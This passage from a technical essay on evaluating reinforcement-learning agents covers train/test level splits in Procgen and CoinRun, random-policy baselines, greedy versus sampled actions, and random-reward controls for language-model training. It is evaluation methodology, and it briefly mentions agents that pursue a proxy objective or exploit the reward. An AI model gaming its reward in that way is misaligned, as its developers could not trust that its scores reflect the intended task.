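| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the agents scored about 67 on new ones. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) found in *Rogue-Gym* that a policy choosing at random between "right" and "jump right" completes about 62% of CoinRun levels, so the agents may have learned little more than to move right.

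The size of the training set also affects comparisons between methods. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100 levels, but the deeper one scored 10 points higher after training on 500. For the small network, the gap between its scores on training and new levels shrank from 32.7 points with 100 training levels to 1.7 with 16,000. About a third of that change came from a lower score on the training levels, so an evaluator should report both scores, not just the gap.

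Cobbe and colleagues ran a similar experiment on all 16 Procgen games, with between 100 and 100,000 training levels. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Because such experiments take a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommend a standard test with 500 training levels on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise around that number, which leaves room for better methods to improve.

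In one experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order and learned almost nothing that helped them elsewhere. This setup resembles the usual way of training on Atari. Each episode began on the same first level, the agent moved to the next level when it finished one, and a single failure ended the episode. The agent could have seen any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth.

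These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and the level counts apply to the networks and training budgets of the time. In 2026, Keshari compared trained agents' scores on held-out Procgen levels with those of random play. In Heist, the agents' scores were indistinguishable from chance, and in BossFight, six training runs were too few to tell whether the agents beat chance. In four other games where the agents' actions had looked random, they scored clearly above chance.

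### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In several games, once the training set is large enough, an agent's performance on it rises as more levels are added. In most machine learning, training performance falls as the set grows, because there is more to memorise. The clearest evidence comes from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over each level. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent on it for two billion steps.

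| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows, the training score first falls, because there are too many levels to memorise, and then rises. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels happen to be much easier than others, and an agent can learn skills on the easy ones that help it with the hard ones. With more levels, it is more likely to learn skills that work across all of them, which raises its score on the training levels too.

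Two billion training steps were not enough for these agents to finish learning. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off at about 20 after roughly six billion steps. The table therefore shows how far agents get with a fixed amount of training, and longer training might change the pattern.

As with the random mazes, agents with similar training scores can perform very differently on new levels. Agents trained on 100 levels and on 102,400 levels both score about 14 on their training levels, but on new levels those trained on 100 score 2.2 and those trained on 102,400 score 13.8.

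### Changed parameters

A generator's settings are usually guesses about the conditions an agent will meet, so it is worth testing what happens when they are wrong. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau first tested this with their ball-throwing arm by multiplying its starting state by a constant, to spread the starts more widely than in training. Agents trained on 100 seeds scored −49.7 from normal starts, −50.3 with a multiplier of 20, and −58.9 with a multiplier of 100 (scores closer to zero are better).

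They also added random errors to the agent's observations, which did much more damage. The table gives the scores for three levels of noise.

| Training seeds | No noise | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −106.0 | −114.8 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −69.0 | −106.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −64.2 | −93.7 |

On new seeds without noise, agents trained on five seeds seem to do almost as well as those trained on 100. With the strongest noise, the five-seed agents do about as badly as the single-seed agents did with the weakest. But the size of the drop is a poor measure of memorisation. At a variance of 0.1, the single-seed agents lose 7 points and the 100-seed agents lose 14, mainly because the single-seed agents started from a lower score.

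The arm tolerated a wide range of starting states but not noisy observations, so a good result for one parameter is weak evidence of a good result for another. Evaluators should change one parameter at a time, test several values, and report the score at each. Moving the coin in CoinRun also changes a parameter, but it mainly tests which goal the agent has learned.

### A different level generator

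An agent can generalise perfectly to new levels from one generator and still depend on patterns specific to that generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using four arcade-style games, each with five hand-designed levels. They wrote a level generator for each game, trained agents on its levels, and tested them on both new generated levels and the hand-designed ones.

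In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen, the training levels got harder whenever the agent won and easier whenever it lost. The trained agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none of the hand-designed levels, which were about as difficult. A random policy won almost nothing on either set, so an evaluator who used only generated levels would have seen a large improvement that seemed to be general.

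In Solarfox, by contrast, a game about collecting gems while avoiding fireballs, an agent trained on the hardest generated levels earned 63% of the maximum score on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the hand-designed ones. This result comes from a single training run, but it shows that scores need not collapse when the test levels come from a different source than the training levels.

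To compare the hand-designed levels with generated ones, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and used principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to plot each level as a point in two dimensions. One of the hand-designed Frogs levels was far from all the others because it has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were close to some generated levels, but the agents still failed on them. In Boulderdash, a game about digging for gems, all five hand-designed levels were far from the generated ones, but agents trained on the hardest generated levels still beat the random policy on them. Such a plot can reveal gaps in a generator, but it can't replace testing agents on the hand-designed levels.

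### Different games and leakage through tuning

A test on different games can evaluate either a trained policy or the method used to train it. To test the policy, the evaluator trains an agent on some games and makes it play others without further learning. To test the method, the developers choose its settings on some games, then train a new agent on each of the others. This second test shows whether the method works without being adjusted to each game, but it can't show that any one agent generalises.

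In their original Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to refine their methods and choose settings such as the learning rate. For the final evaluation, they used 50 other games, drawn at random from 123 suitable ones. They recommend that developers run the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

The split between tuning and test games exposed a weakness in DISCO, one of the five feature methods compared. DISCO is designed to find moving objects, sort them into classes such as "car" or "chicken", and track their positions and speeds. Its results on the five tuning games were reasonable, though often the lowest of the five methods, but it failed completely on several test games.

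| Game | DISCO | Range of the other four methods | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (tuning) | 755 | 860 to 987 | 288 |
| Space Invaders (tuning) | 239 | 204 to 250 | 156 |
| Battle Zone (test) | 0 | 12,751 to 15,820 | 2,920 |
| Enduro (test) | 0 | 96 to 129 | 0 |
| River Raid (test) | 0 | 1,310 to 1,904 | 1,609 |
| Time Pilot (test) | 0 | 1,728 to 3,741 | 3,459 |

Across all 55 games, DISCO did significantly worse than BASS in 48 and better in five. BASS is a simpler method based on the colours in each part of the screen. A reader who saw only the results from the tuning games might have concluded that DISCO was slightly weaker than the other methods but basically sound.

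Later researchers did not apply this split consistently. Machado and colleagues note that some tuned their settings on the whole collection of games and others tuned them separately for each game. The resulting scores can't show how well a method would do on a game it wasn't tuned for.

This kind of leakage happens through the developers, even if the agent never sees a test task in training. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "evaluation overfitting" for any case where an algorithm does well in an evaluation but not on the wider range of tasks the evaluation represents. In an extreme example, a program with the solution to Mountain Car built in would beat every algorithm that has to learn it. Well-meaning researchers can do the same on a smaller scale each time they adjust a setting and check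 the score again.

An agent can reasonably specialise in the conditions it is meant for. If a helicopter will fly only in light winds, it makes sense to design its controller for light winds. Overfitting means specialising in the test conditions at the expense of the intended ones, so the developers first have to say what the intended conditions are.

Whiteson and colleagues propose defining a distribution of environments, then tuning agents on some and testing them on others. To demonstrate this, they created many variants of three classic control tasks, which differed in the amount of noise, the starting states and the scale of the observations. They compared three kinds of agent, trying 3,024 combinations of settings for each on 25 environments, and ran the best combination for each on 100 new ones. An agent that adjusted to the scale of its observations clearly beat one with a fixed range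 and roughly matched one that had been told the right range. On a single environment, the designer could have found the right range by trial and error, and the adjustment would have seemed useless. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environments to favour the adaptive agent.

Fresh test environments also remove the bias that comes from picking the highest score. If 3,024 combinations were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about 3.5 standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20 checkpoints.

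Developers who know the distribution of environments can still specialise their agents to it, which is a problem when the distribution only approximates real conditions. Whiteson and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution secret and giving developers only a sample of environments for tuning. This requires a trusted third party to run the test, so they think it suits competitions better than comparisons over many years. Private test sets for language-model agents use the same idea.

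Choosing when to stop training can also leak information about the test tasks. Kanagawa and Kaneko trained agents on 10 dungeons of a game modelled on Rogue, in which the player looks for gold and for stairs to the next floor, and tested them on 1,000 others. All six versions of their method beat the random policy on the new dungeons early in training, but four had fallen below it by the end. A developer who used these test results to pick the agent from the early peak would have been using the 1,000 dungeons as tuning data.

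### A checklist for a clean split

1. Write down the claim first, then choose test tasks at the matching distance. A claim about hand-designed levels needs hand-designed levels in the test.
2. Make three sets: one for training, one for choosing settings and checkpoints, and one for the final test. If the claim is about a method that should work across games, divide the games in the same way.
3. Reserve separate ranges of seeds for the sets. Kanagawa and Kaneko trained on seeds 0 to 9 and tested on 1000 to 1999. Drawing seeds at random can cause overlaps. CoinRun has about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and agents with unlimited levels saw about two million of them, so around five of the 10,000 test episodes would have used a familiar level. That is harmless, but with a smaller generator it might not be.
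4. Compare the levels themselves, because different seeds can produce the same one. Remove any test level that also occurs in the training or tuning set.
5. Check that the test levels can be solved. Procgen's designers believe that more than 99% of theirs can, but a new generator may do worse.
6. When the claim is about a training method, draw a new training set for each run, as in the CoinRun experiment. Otherwise the result may depend on one lucky set of levels.
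7. Before looking at any test results, fix the evaluation seeds, the rule for selecting actions and the statistical tests.
8. Run the random policy on both the training levels and the test levels, as Keshari recommends, since one set may be easier than the other. Add a simple policy that exploits whatever the levels have in common, such as always running right.
9. Turn off all learning during the test, and report the number of training levels, both scores and the gap.
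10. Use the final test set once. If the result leads to any change in the agent or the method, move that set to the tuning data and draw a new one.

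## Reading training score, test score and baseline together

With a clean split and a set of baselines, an evaluator can compare an agent's score on training levels, its score on held-out levels, and the score of a baseline policy that has not learned the task. Any of these scores can mislead without the other two, and so can the generalisation gap, which leaves out the baseline. Keshari's 2026 study of eight Procgen games contains examples of each mistake.

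### Measuring all three on the same levels

Keshari used PPO to train agents on 200 easy levels of each game and tested them on 100 others. Each game had six training runs of 8 million steps, three for each of two network designs, and three of the games also had runs of 25 million steps. Each trained agent played 384 episodes on each set of levels with sampled actions and another 384 with greedy actions, always taking the most probable one. A uniform random policy played the same levels in the same test program.

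Procgen draws a different selection of test levels each time unless the evaluator fixes the seed, and this can change a conclusion. When Keshari compared the two network designs on unseen Heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three selections. The final analysis therefore averages over three fixed selections. It also corrects for testing eight games, although Keshari chose the tests only after seeing a first round of results.

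The table gives normalised scores with sampled actions for six of the eight games. Zero on this scale corresponds to the published score of a blind policy, so random play usually scores below zero.

| Game and training steps | Agent, training levels | Agent, new levels | Random, training levels | Random, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 25 million | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| FruitBot, 25 million | 0.84 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
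| Heist, 25 million | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Miner, 8 million | 0.52 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| CoinRun, 8 million | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Dodgeball, 8 million | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

In Heist, the player collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem worth 10 points. The agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on new ones. With Procgen's references of 3.5 and 10, these become

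$$\frac{6.94 - 3.5}{10 - 3.5} = 0.53 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.00 - 3.5}{10 - 3.5} = -0.08 .$$

The agents found the gem in 69% of training levels and 30% of new ones, while random play found it in 35% and 32%. Training doubled the success rate on the training levels, but what the agents learned did not transfer to new ones. On new levels, the upper end of the 95% interval for the agents' advantage over random play is about 4 percentage points.

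In Dodgeball, the normalised gap is only 0.03, mainly because the agents learned so little. They averaged 1.69 points out of a possible 19 on training levels. The same gap would be an excellent result for an agent that played well. Cobbe and colleagues also attributed some of the small gaps in their original Procgen results to agents learning little in training. The Dodgeball agents did learn something, since they averaged 1.09 on new levels and the random policy averaged 0.47, a statistically clear difference.

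One way to use all the numbers is to calculate how much of the agent's advantage over random play survives on new levels:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score on new levels} - \text{random score on new levels}}{\text{agent's score on training levels} - \text{random score on training levels}} .$$

In Keshari's raw scores, the share of the agents' training advantage over the random baseline that remained on test levels was 92% for StarPilot, 81% for FruitBot, 76% for Miner, 55% for Dodgeball and −4% for Heist. Dodgeball has the smallest normalised gap of the five games in absolute value, yet its agents lost nearly half of their small advantage. The ratio becomes unreliable when the advantage on training levels is close to zero.

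An agent with a larger gap can still score higher on new levels, so choosing the agent with the smaller gap can mean choosing the weaker one. In StarPilot, the average raw gap was −0.23 points in runs of 8 million steps and 2.11 in runs of 25 million, but the score on new levels rose from 18.4 to 27.9. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain all of the improvement.

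Comparing the gaps of two methods can mislead in the same way. After 25 million steps of Heist, two network designs scored about 3.3 and 2.7 on new levels, while random play scored 3.15, so neither had shown that it could do better than chance. Yet one design's gap was 1.06 points smaller than the other's, a highly significant difference that on its own looks like better generalisation.

### The same CoinRun agents with two scores

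On unseen CoinRun levels, Keshari's agents had a normalised score of 0.14 with sampled actions and −0.29 with greedy ones, compared with −0.34 for random play. Agents get a reward only for collecting the coin, so the raw scores convert directly into the number of coins collected.

| Policy | Normalised score | Raw score | Levels where it gets the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, sampled actions | 0.14 | 5.72 | 57% |
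| Agents, greedy actions | −0.29 | 3.57 | 36% |
| Uniform random | −0.34 | 3.28 | 33% |

The same trained networks therefore beat random play by either 24 or 3 percentage points, depending on how the evaluator selects their actions. The greedy score is also an average over two network designs, one of which got the coin in 48% of levels and the other in 23%.

Even 57% does not show much skill. The blind policy's published score corresponds to 50%, and on an earlier version of CoinRun, Kanagawa and Kaneko completed 62% of levels by choosing "right" or "jump right" with equal probability. Keshari notes that beating random play shows only that an agent is better than chance. These agents had also trained for a fairly short time and scored clearly lower than Procgen's own agents at the same stage, so their results are weak evidence of how well a fully trained agent plays CoinRun.

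### Why greedy play can be worse than chance

The difference between sampled and greedy actions is most striking in Miner. With sampled actions, the agents averaged 5.93 on new levels, about five times the random policy's 1.17. With greedy actions, they averaged 0.60, and all six runs scored below the random policy.

The likely reason is that a greedy policy without memory repeats its mistake whenever it returns to the same situation, like the maze agent that circles at a junction, while a sampled policy eventually tries something else.

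Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed this with a guessing task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name its type. It loses a point for each wrong guess, and the picture stays the same until it guesses correctly. A trained DQN agent repeated its wrong guesses and did worse on new pictures than versions of the same agent that changed their answer after a mistake.

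Suppose there are two possible answers, the agent's first choice is right for 90% of new pictures, and an episode ends after 500 guesses. A greedy agent, which always guesses its first choice, makes no mistakes on 90% of pictures and 500 on each of the rest, an average of 50. An agent that guesses at random averages one mistake, so the greedy agent does much worse than chance even though its first choice is usually right. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory picks each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here those probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the policy averages 0.6 mistakes.

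In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a DQN agent got stuck like this in GoldDigger, a game about collecting jewels. On a new level with an extra wall, the agent got trapped in a corner and averaged −1.2 when it took only greedy actions. It averaged 105.8 when it sometimes took other actions, and random play averaged 9.3.

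Randomness doesn't always help. In TreasureKeeper, another of their games, touching a monster ends the game, and greedy agents won more often. Keshari's FruitBot agents also scored higher with greedy actions in all six of the shorter runs. Because the effect of randomness varies, no fixed correction can convert a sampled score into a greedy one.

Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions explain the below-random scores. Procgen has 15 actions, but several can have the same effect. If an agent gives three "left" actions a probability of 0.15 each and "up" a probability of 0.2, it prefers going left, but a greedy rule sends it up. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores stayed below random play in both games. Duplicate actions are probably not the main cause,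 although the experiment doesn't prove that repetition is.

Language models can get stuck for a related reason. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues found that a small reasoning model fell into repetition in 30% of its greedy answers to contest mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it was trained on. They argue that a model can learn to move forward without learning which step to take. If it splits a probability of 0.7 evenly among five possible forward steps, each gets 0.14. An easy step with a probability of 0.3, such as restating a known fact, is then the most probable, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable steps more likely, reduces the repetition, but the model still hasn't learned which step is right, so its answers remain longer than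 necessary.

When an agent scores much better with sampled actions than with greedy ones, it has learned something useful but depends on chance to escape its mistakes. If it will act greedily in deployment, the greedy score is the relevant one, even if it is below the random baseline.

### Why entropy can't replace a baseline

Developers often monitor a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over its actions:

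$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s) .$$

The entropy of a policy is 0 if it always picks the same action in a given state, and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ if it picks uniformly among Procgen's 15 actions. A policy with high entropy may seem close to random, but high entropy doesn't by itself show that training has failed.

With a cutoff of 2.0, this test would have flagged six of Keshari's eight games after 8 million steps. One of them was Miner, where the agents had an entropy of 2.09 but scored five times as much as random play. Much of this entropy came from duplicate actions. An agent that always goes left, but divides its probability equally among three "left" actions, has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. To find the duplicates, Keshari copied 400 states from each game, tried every action from each one, and compared the results. The games had only 4 to 11 distinct actions, and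 between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from choices among duplicates.

High entropy is still a useful warning about greedy evaluation, since both games where greedy play scored significantly below random were among the six. But only a comparison with the baseline shows whether the agent does better than chance.

### A decision table

In this table, "baseline" means the strongest uninformed policy the evaluator has tested, scored separately on each set of levels. The evaluator should use interval estimates of the differences between scores to decide whether one score is "near" or "well above" another.

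| Training score | Score on new levels | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Well above baseline | Near the training score | The agent learned something that works on new levels from this generator |
| Well above baseline | Between the training score and the baseline | Some of what it learned carries over, and some works only on the training levels |
| Well above baseline | Near baseline | It learned its training levels and little that transfers |
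| Near baseline | Near baseline | Training achieved little, or the baseline is already close to the best possible score |
| Near baseline | Well above baseline | The test levels may be easier for this agent, or the two evaluations may differ by mistake |
| Any | Reliably below baseline | Something systematic is holding the score down, and the evaluator needs to watch episodes |

With random play as the baseline, StarPilot belongs in the first row, FruitBot in the second, and Heist, after its longer runs, in the third. Dodgeball is close to the fourth. An agent in the first row may still be pursuing a proxy objective or exploiting the reward.

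The fourth row covers two different situations, and the raw scores help separate them. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, trained agents on Missile Command, where the player protects cities from missiles. Every agent won every game on the fifth level, including agents that had trained only on a different level. The fifth level has more cities than missiles, so the player can't lose. Some of the winning agents scored −7.

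### Competition entries that did no better than random

The General Video Game AI learning competition tested agents on new levels and included a random agent in its rankings. From 2018 onwards, developers received two levels of each of three games, and the organisers tested their agents on three hidden levels per game. Balla and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even the best entries did no better than the random agent on these tests. Hu and colleagues published the later results, which only partly support this claim.

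| Competition | Player | Points | Wins in 180 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2019 | mballa | 174 | 10 |
| | Random | 158 | 1 |
| | Ben | 151 | 14 |
| Second of 2019 | Random | 158 | 9 |
| | mballa | 153 | 20 |
| | TNTBot | 124 | 1 |
| | UjiAgent | 120 | 0 |
| 2020 | Xybb | 189 | 10 |
| | Random | 149 | 4 |
| | Best of the other four entries | 129 | 2 |

The random player won the second competition of 2019 on points, although mballa won more than twice as many games. Entries earned points for their rank on each level, which was based first on average score and then on wins. In 2020, Xybb, which used Hu and colleagues' own method, clearly beat the random player, but the other four entries did not. Two of those four were designed to play at random in two of the three games.

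The agents with these results may still have learned something. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *General Video Game AI* that a sample DQN agent averaged 61.5 on one hidden level, which closely resembled a training level, but only −1 and 0.3 on the other two levels of that game, about the same as the random player. In some early editions, the hidden levels also had a different screen size from the training levels, which made some programs fail. A score near random can therefore come from a technical fault, which evaluators should rule out before blaming the learning method.

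### Scores reliably below random

Bad luck can make an agent score below random play in one test, but not repeatedly. A score that stays below random usually means that the agent's behaviour has a pattern that lowers its score.

An agent that scores below random on unseen levels may be stuck, like the greedy policies in Miner and GoldDigger, or it may be following a memorised route in the wrong place. In WaterPuzzle, a maze game where the player takes a key to a door, three versions of Hu and colleagues' PPO agent won every game on both training levels. Each then scored 0 in all 60 games on the hidden levels, where random play averaged 2.8, 0.3 and 3.0. Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 Procgen mazes and found that its score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from. An evaluator can test for a stuck policy by adding some randomness to its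 actions, and by checking whether it keeps returning to the same few states.

An agent with the wrong goal can do even worse, because its skill takes it away from the reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent kept following it and scored far below random. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. Adding randomness to its actions might raise its score, but recordings of its behaviour would show it competently following its partner, which a stuck agent doesn't do.

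An agent that is making progress can also score below random if the reward penalizes acting. In the Deep Sea task, each move to the right carries a small penalty, and only an unbroken series of right moves earns the reward. Random play on 50 rows returns about −0.005. An agent that has learned to go right on 80% of its moves almost never completes the series but incurs more penalties, so it returns about −0.008. At 99%, it would return about 0.6. A policy that always goes left returns 0. When the most passive policy beats random play, a score below random may mean only that the agent is more active than random play.

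The opposite problem is an agent that does too little. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested small language models, without further training, on a strategy game written for the study. Llama 3.1 8B could choose only from a list of legal moves, but it won only 5 of 50 games against a random player and lost 37. It averaged 0.9 moves before ending its turn, compared with the random player's 2.8, and left units and money unused. Passivity was only part of the problem, since a Qwen model that made 2.7 moves per turn didn't beat the random player either. "End turn" was always listed last, but shuffling the options didn't make either model better than random.

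When Llama and another small model had to write their moves as free text instead, 98% of their moves were invalid, and each invalid move ended the turn. They lost every game to the random player. Evaluators should count invalid actions separately, because a score like this mostly measures whether the model can follow the required format.

In some games, random play is a strong strategy. *SocialGym* (2026) rates language models against a random player in 18 games, using the Elo system from chess. The median model was 205 points above random in games with hidden roles, but only 10 above in a group of simple games that includes rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every strategy wins a third of the time, so a score near random doesn't show how skilled a model is. Two models scored 68 and 97 points below random in that group. Their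 ratings also depend on games against other models, where a predictable player can lose to an opponent that detects the pattern.

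## Training with a random reward as a control

A random-reward control repeats an agent's training with a meaningless reward to measure how much of the agent's improvement came from the real reward, since training can also change an agent in other ways. Comparing the agent with a random policy can't separate these effects, because a random policy only shows what an agent scores if it knows nothing about the task. The control matters most when the agent starts from a model that already has skills, as language-model agents do.

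### Running the control

The control run uses the same starting model, training tasks, number of steps and settings as the real run, and only the reward changes. If the developers tried several settings or kept the best of several checkpoints, the control should get the same number of attempts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines a version for language models in which a fair coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, regardless of the question or answer. Rewarding only wrong answers would not be random, because the reward would still depend on which answers are right.

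The evaluator then tests the starting model and both trained models on the same held-out tasks, scored with the real reward. The gain from training splits into two parts:

$$J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{start}} = (J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{random}}) + (J_{\text{random}} - J_{\text{start}}) .$$

The first bracket is the advantage of the real reward over a random one, and the second is what training achieves without any information about the task.

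| Score after random-reward training | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Near the starting score, with the real-reward score well above | The information in the reward caused the gain |
| Between the starting score and the real-reward score | Only the lead over the control is evidence that the reward helped |
| Near the real-reward score, with both above the start | The gain is not evidence that the reward taught the agent anything |
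| Below the starting score | This kind of training can do damage, so beating the control is not enough, and the agent must also beat the starting model |

An agent can still learn from a random reward if the total reward depends on the length of the episode. Suppose every step in the maze gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent receives half a point per step on average, so it can learn to avoid the exit and collect about 250 points in 500 steps. If each step instead gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, every policy has an expected return of 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from the reward.

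### Randomised rewards in simulated tasks

Agents can memorise a random reward that stays the same, unlike a coin flip that changes every time. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used such a reward to test simulated agents for memorisation. They divided the space of possible states into three equal bins and drew a random multiplier between −1 and 1 for each. With probability $p$, they multiplied a bin's reward by its multiplier. Each training seed had its own fixed multipliers. They trained agents on the distorted reward, with either one seed or 100, and tested them on the original reward.

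The multipliers average zero, so a state whose true reward is $r$ has an average distorted reward of

$$(1-p)\,r + p \cdot 0 = (1-p)\,r .$$

With $p = 0.5$, the distortions average out over many seeds and leave half of the true reward, which still favours the same policies. An agent trained with a single seed gets only one set of distortions, so it can't separate them from the true reward.

The results fit this reasoning. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, agents trained on one seed learned the random reward, most noticeably at $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$. Agents trained on 100 seeds learned the true task until $p$ reached 1, when no true signal was left and their performance collapsed. The ball-throwing arm gave similar results, with much more variation between the single-seed runs. In another experiment, an agent uncovered parts of a picture of a handwritten digit and had to name the digit.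 When the labels were random, a large enough network learned the labels of all 10,000 training pictures but could not generalise to new ones.

CartPole is a poor task for this test, as Zhang, Ballas and Pineau warn in a footnote. Its true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls. An agent that finds positive reward anywhere, even random reward, has a reason to prolong the episode, which it can do only by balancing the pole. Even when all three bins are distorted, at least one multiplier is positive in seven out of eight cases. An agent trained on a random reward may therefore do well on the real task because both rewards encourage longer episodes. Before using a random reward, evaluators should check whether it encourages behaviour that the real task also rewards.

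### A 21-point gain from coin flips

The best-known random-reward experiment on language models produced a large gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, several times, changing only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
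|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with a coin-flip reward produced a 21.4-point gain, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, so correct rewards added only 7.7 points over the control. Without the control, the 29.1-point gain would have looked like strong evidence that the model had learned from the reward.

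Llama and OLMo2 models, from two other open families, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards, while correct rewards clearly improved the OLMo2 models. The results also depended on the test problems. On the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, which is less than two questions in either direction.

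It is surprising that coin flips do anything at all. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. If $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} .$$

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Coin flips penalise correct responses as often as they reward them, so the model's existing ability to answer many questions correctly doesn't explain the gain. The average advantage of any response is zero, so the updates should cancel out on average.

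When Shao and colleagues set the probability of a reward to zero, the model didn't change, because every response got the same reward and so none had an advantage. Training with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points in every case.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. GRPO maximises

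$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, positive advantages stop pushing it up, but negative ones can still push it down. After a fall of more than 20%, the reverse is true. Random rewards therefore no longer cancel out outside this range, and on average they push the token back towards it.

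Clipping affects rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its reasoning, though it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose as high as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59%. More frequent code alone explains only about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the model is unusually good at the questions where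 it switched to code. Shao and colleagues call code a case study rather than a complete explanation, and say that less repetition also helped.

Prompting experiments support the idea that the habit of writing code matters. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without further training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right less often with code than without it, so strengthening the habit would not help.

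The two rewards may also work in different ways. With correct rewards, the share of responses containing code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. It would therefore be wrong to attribute 21.4 of the 29.1 points to the process that operates under random rewards.

The evidence that clipping explains the gains from random rewards is mixed. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, but results varied widely between seeds and some runs still improved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, but accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the typical size of the unclipped update was at least 17 times that of the correction from clipping.

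This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs. Under random rewards, the large unclipped updates point in random directions and partly cancel out, while a small push in a consistent direction can add up over hundreds of steps. But if models improve without any clipping, clipping can't be the only cause of the improvement.

### Memorised test problems

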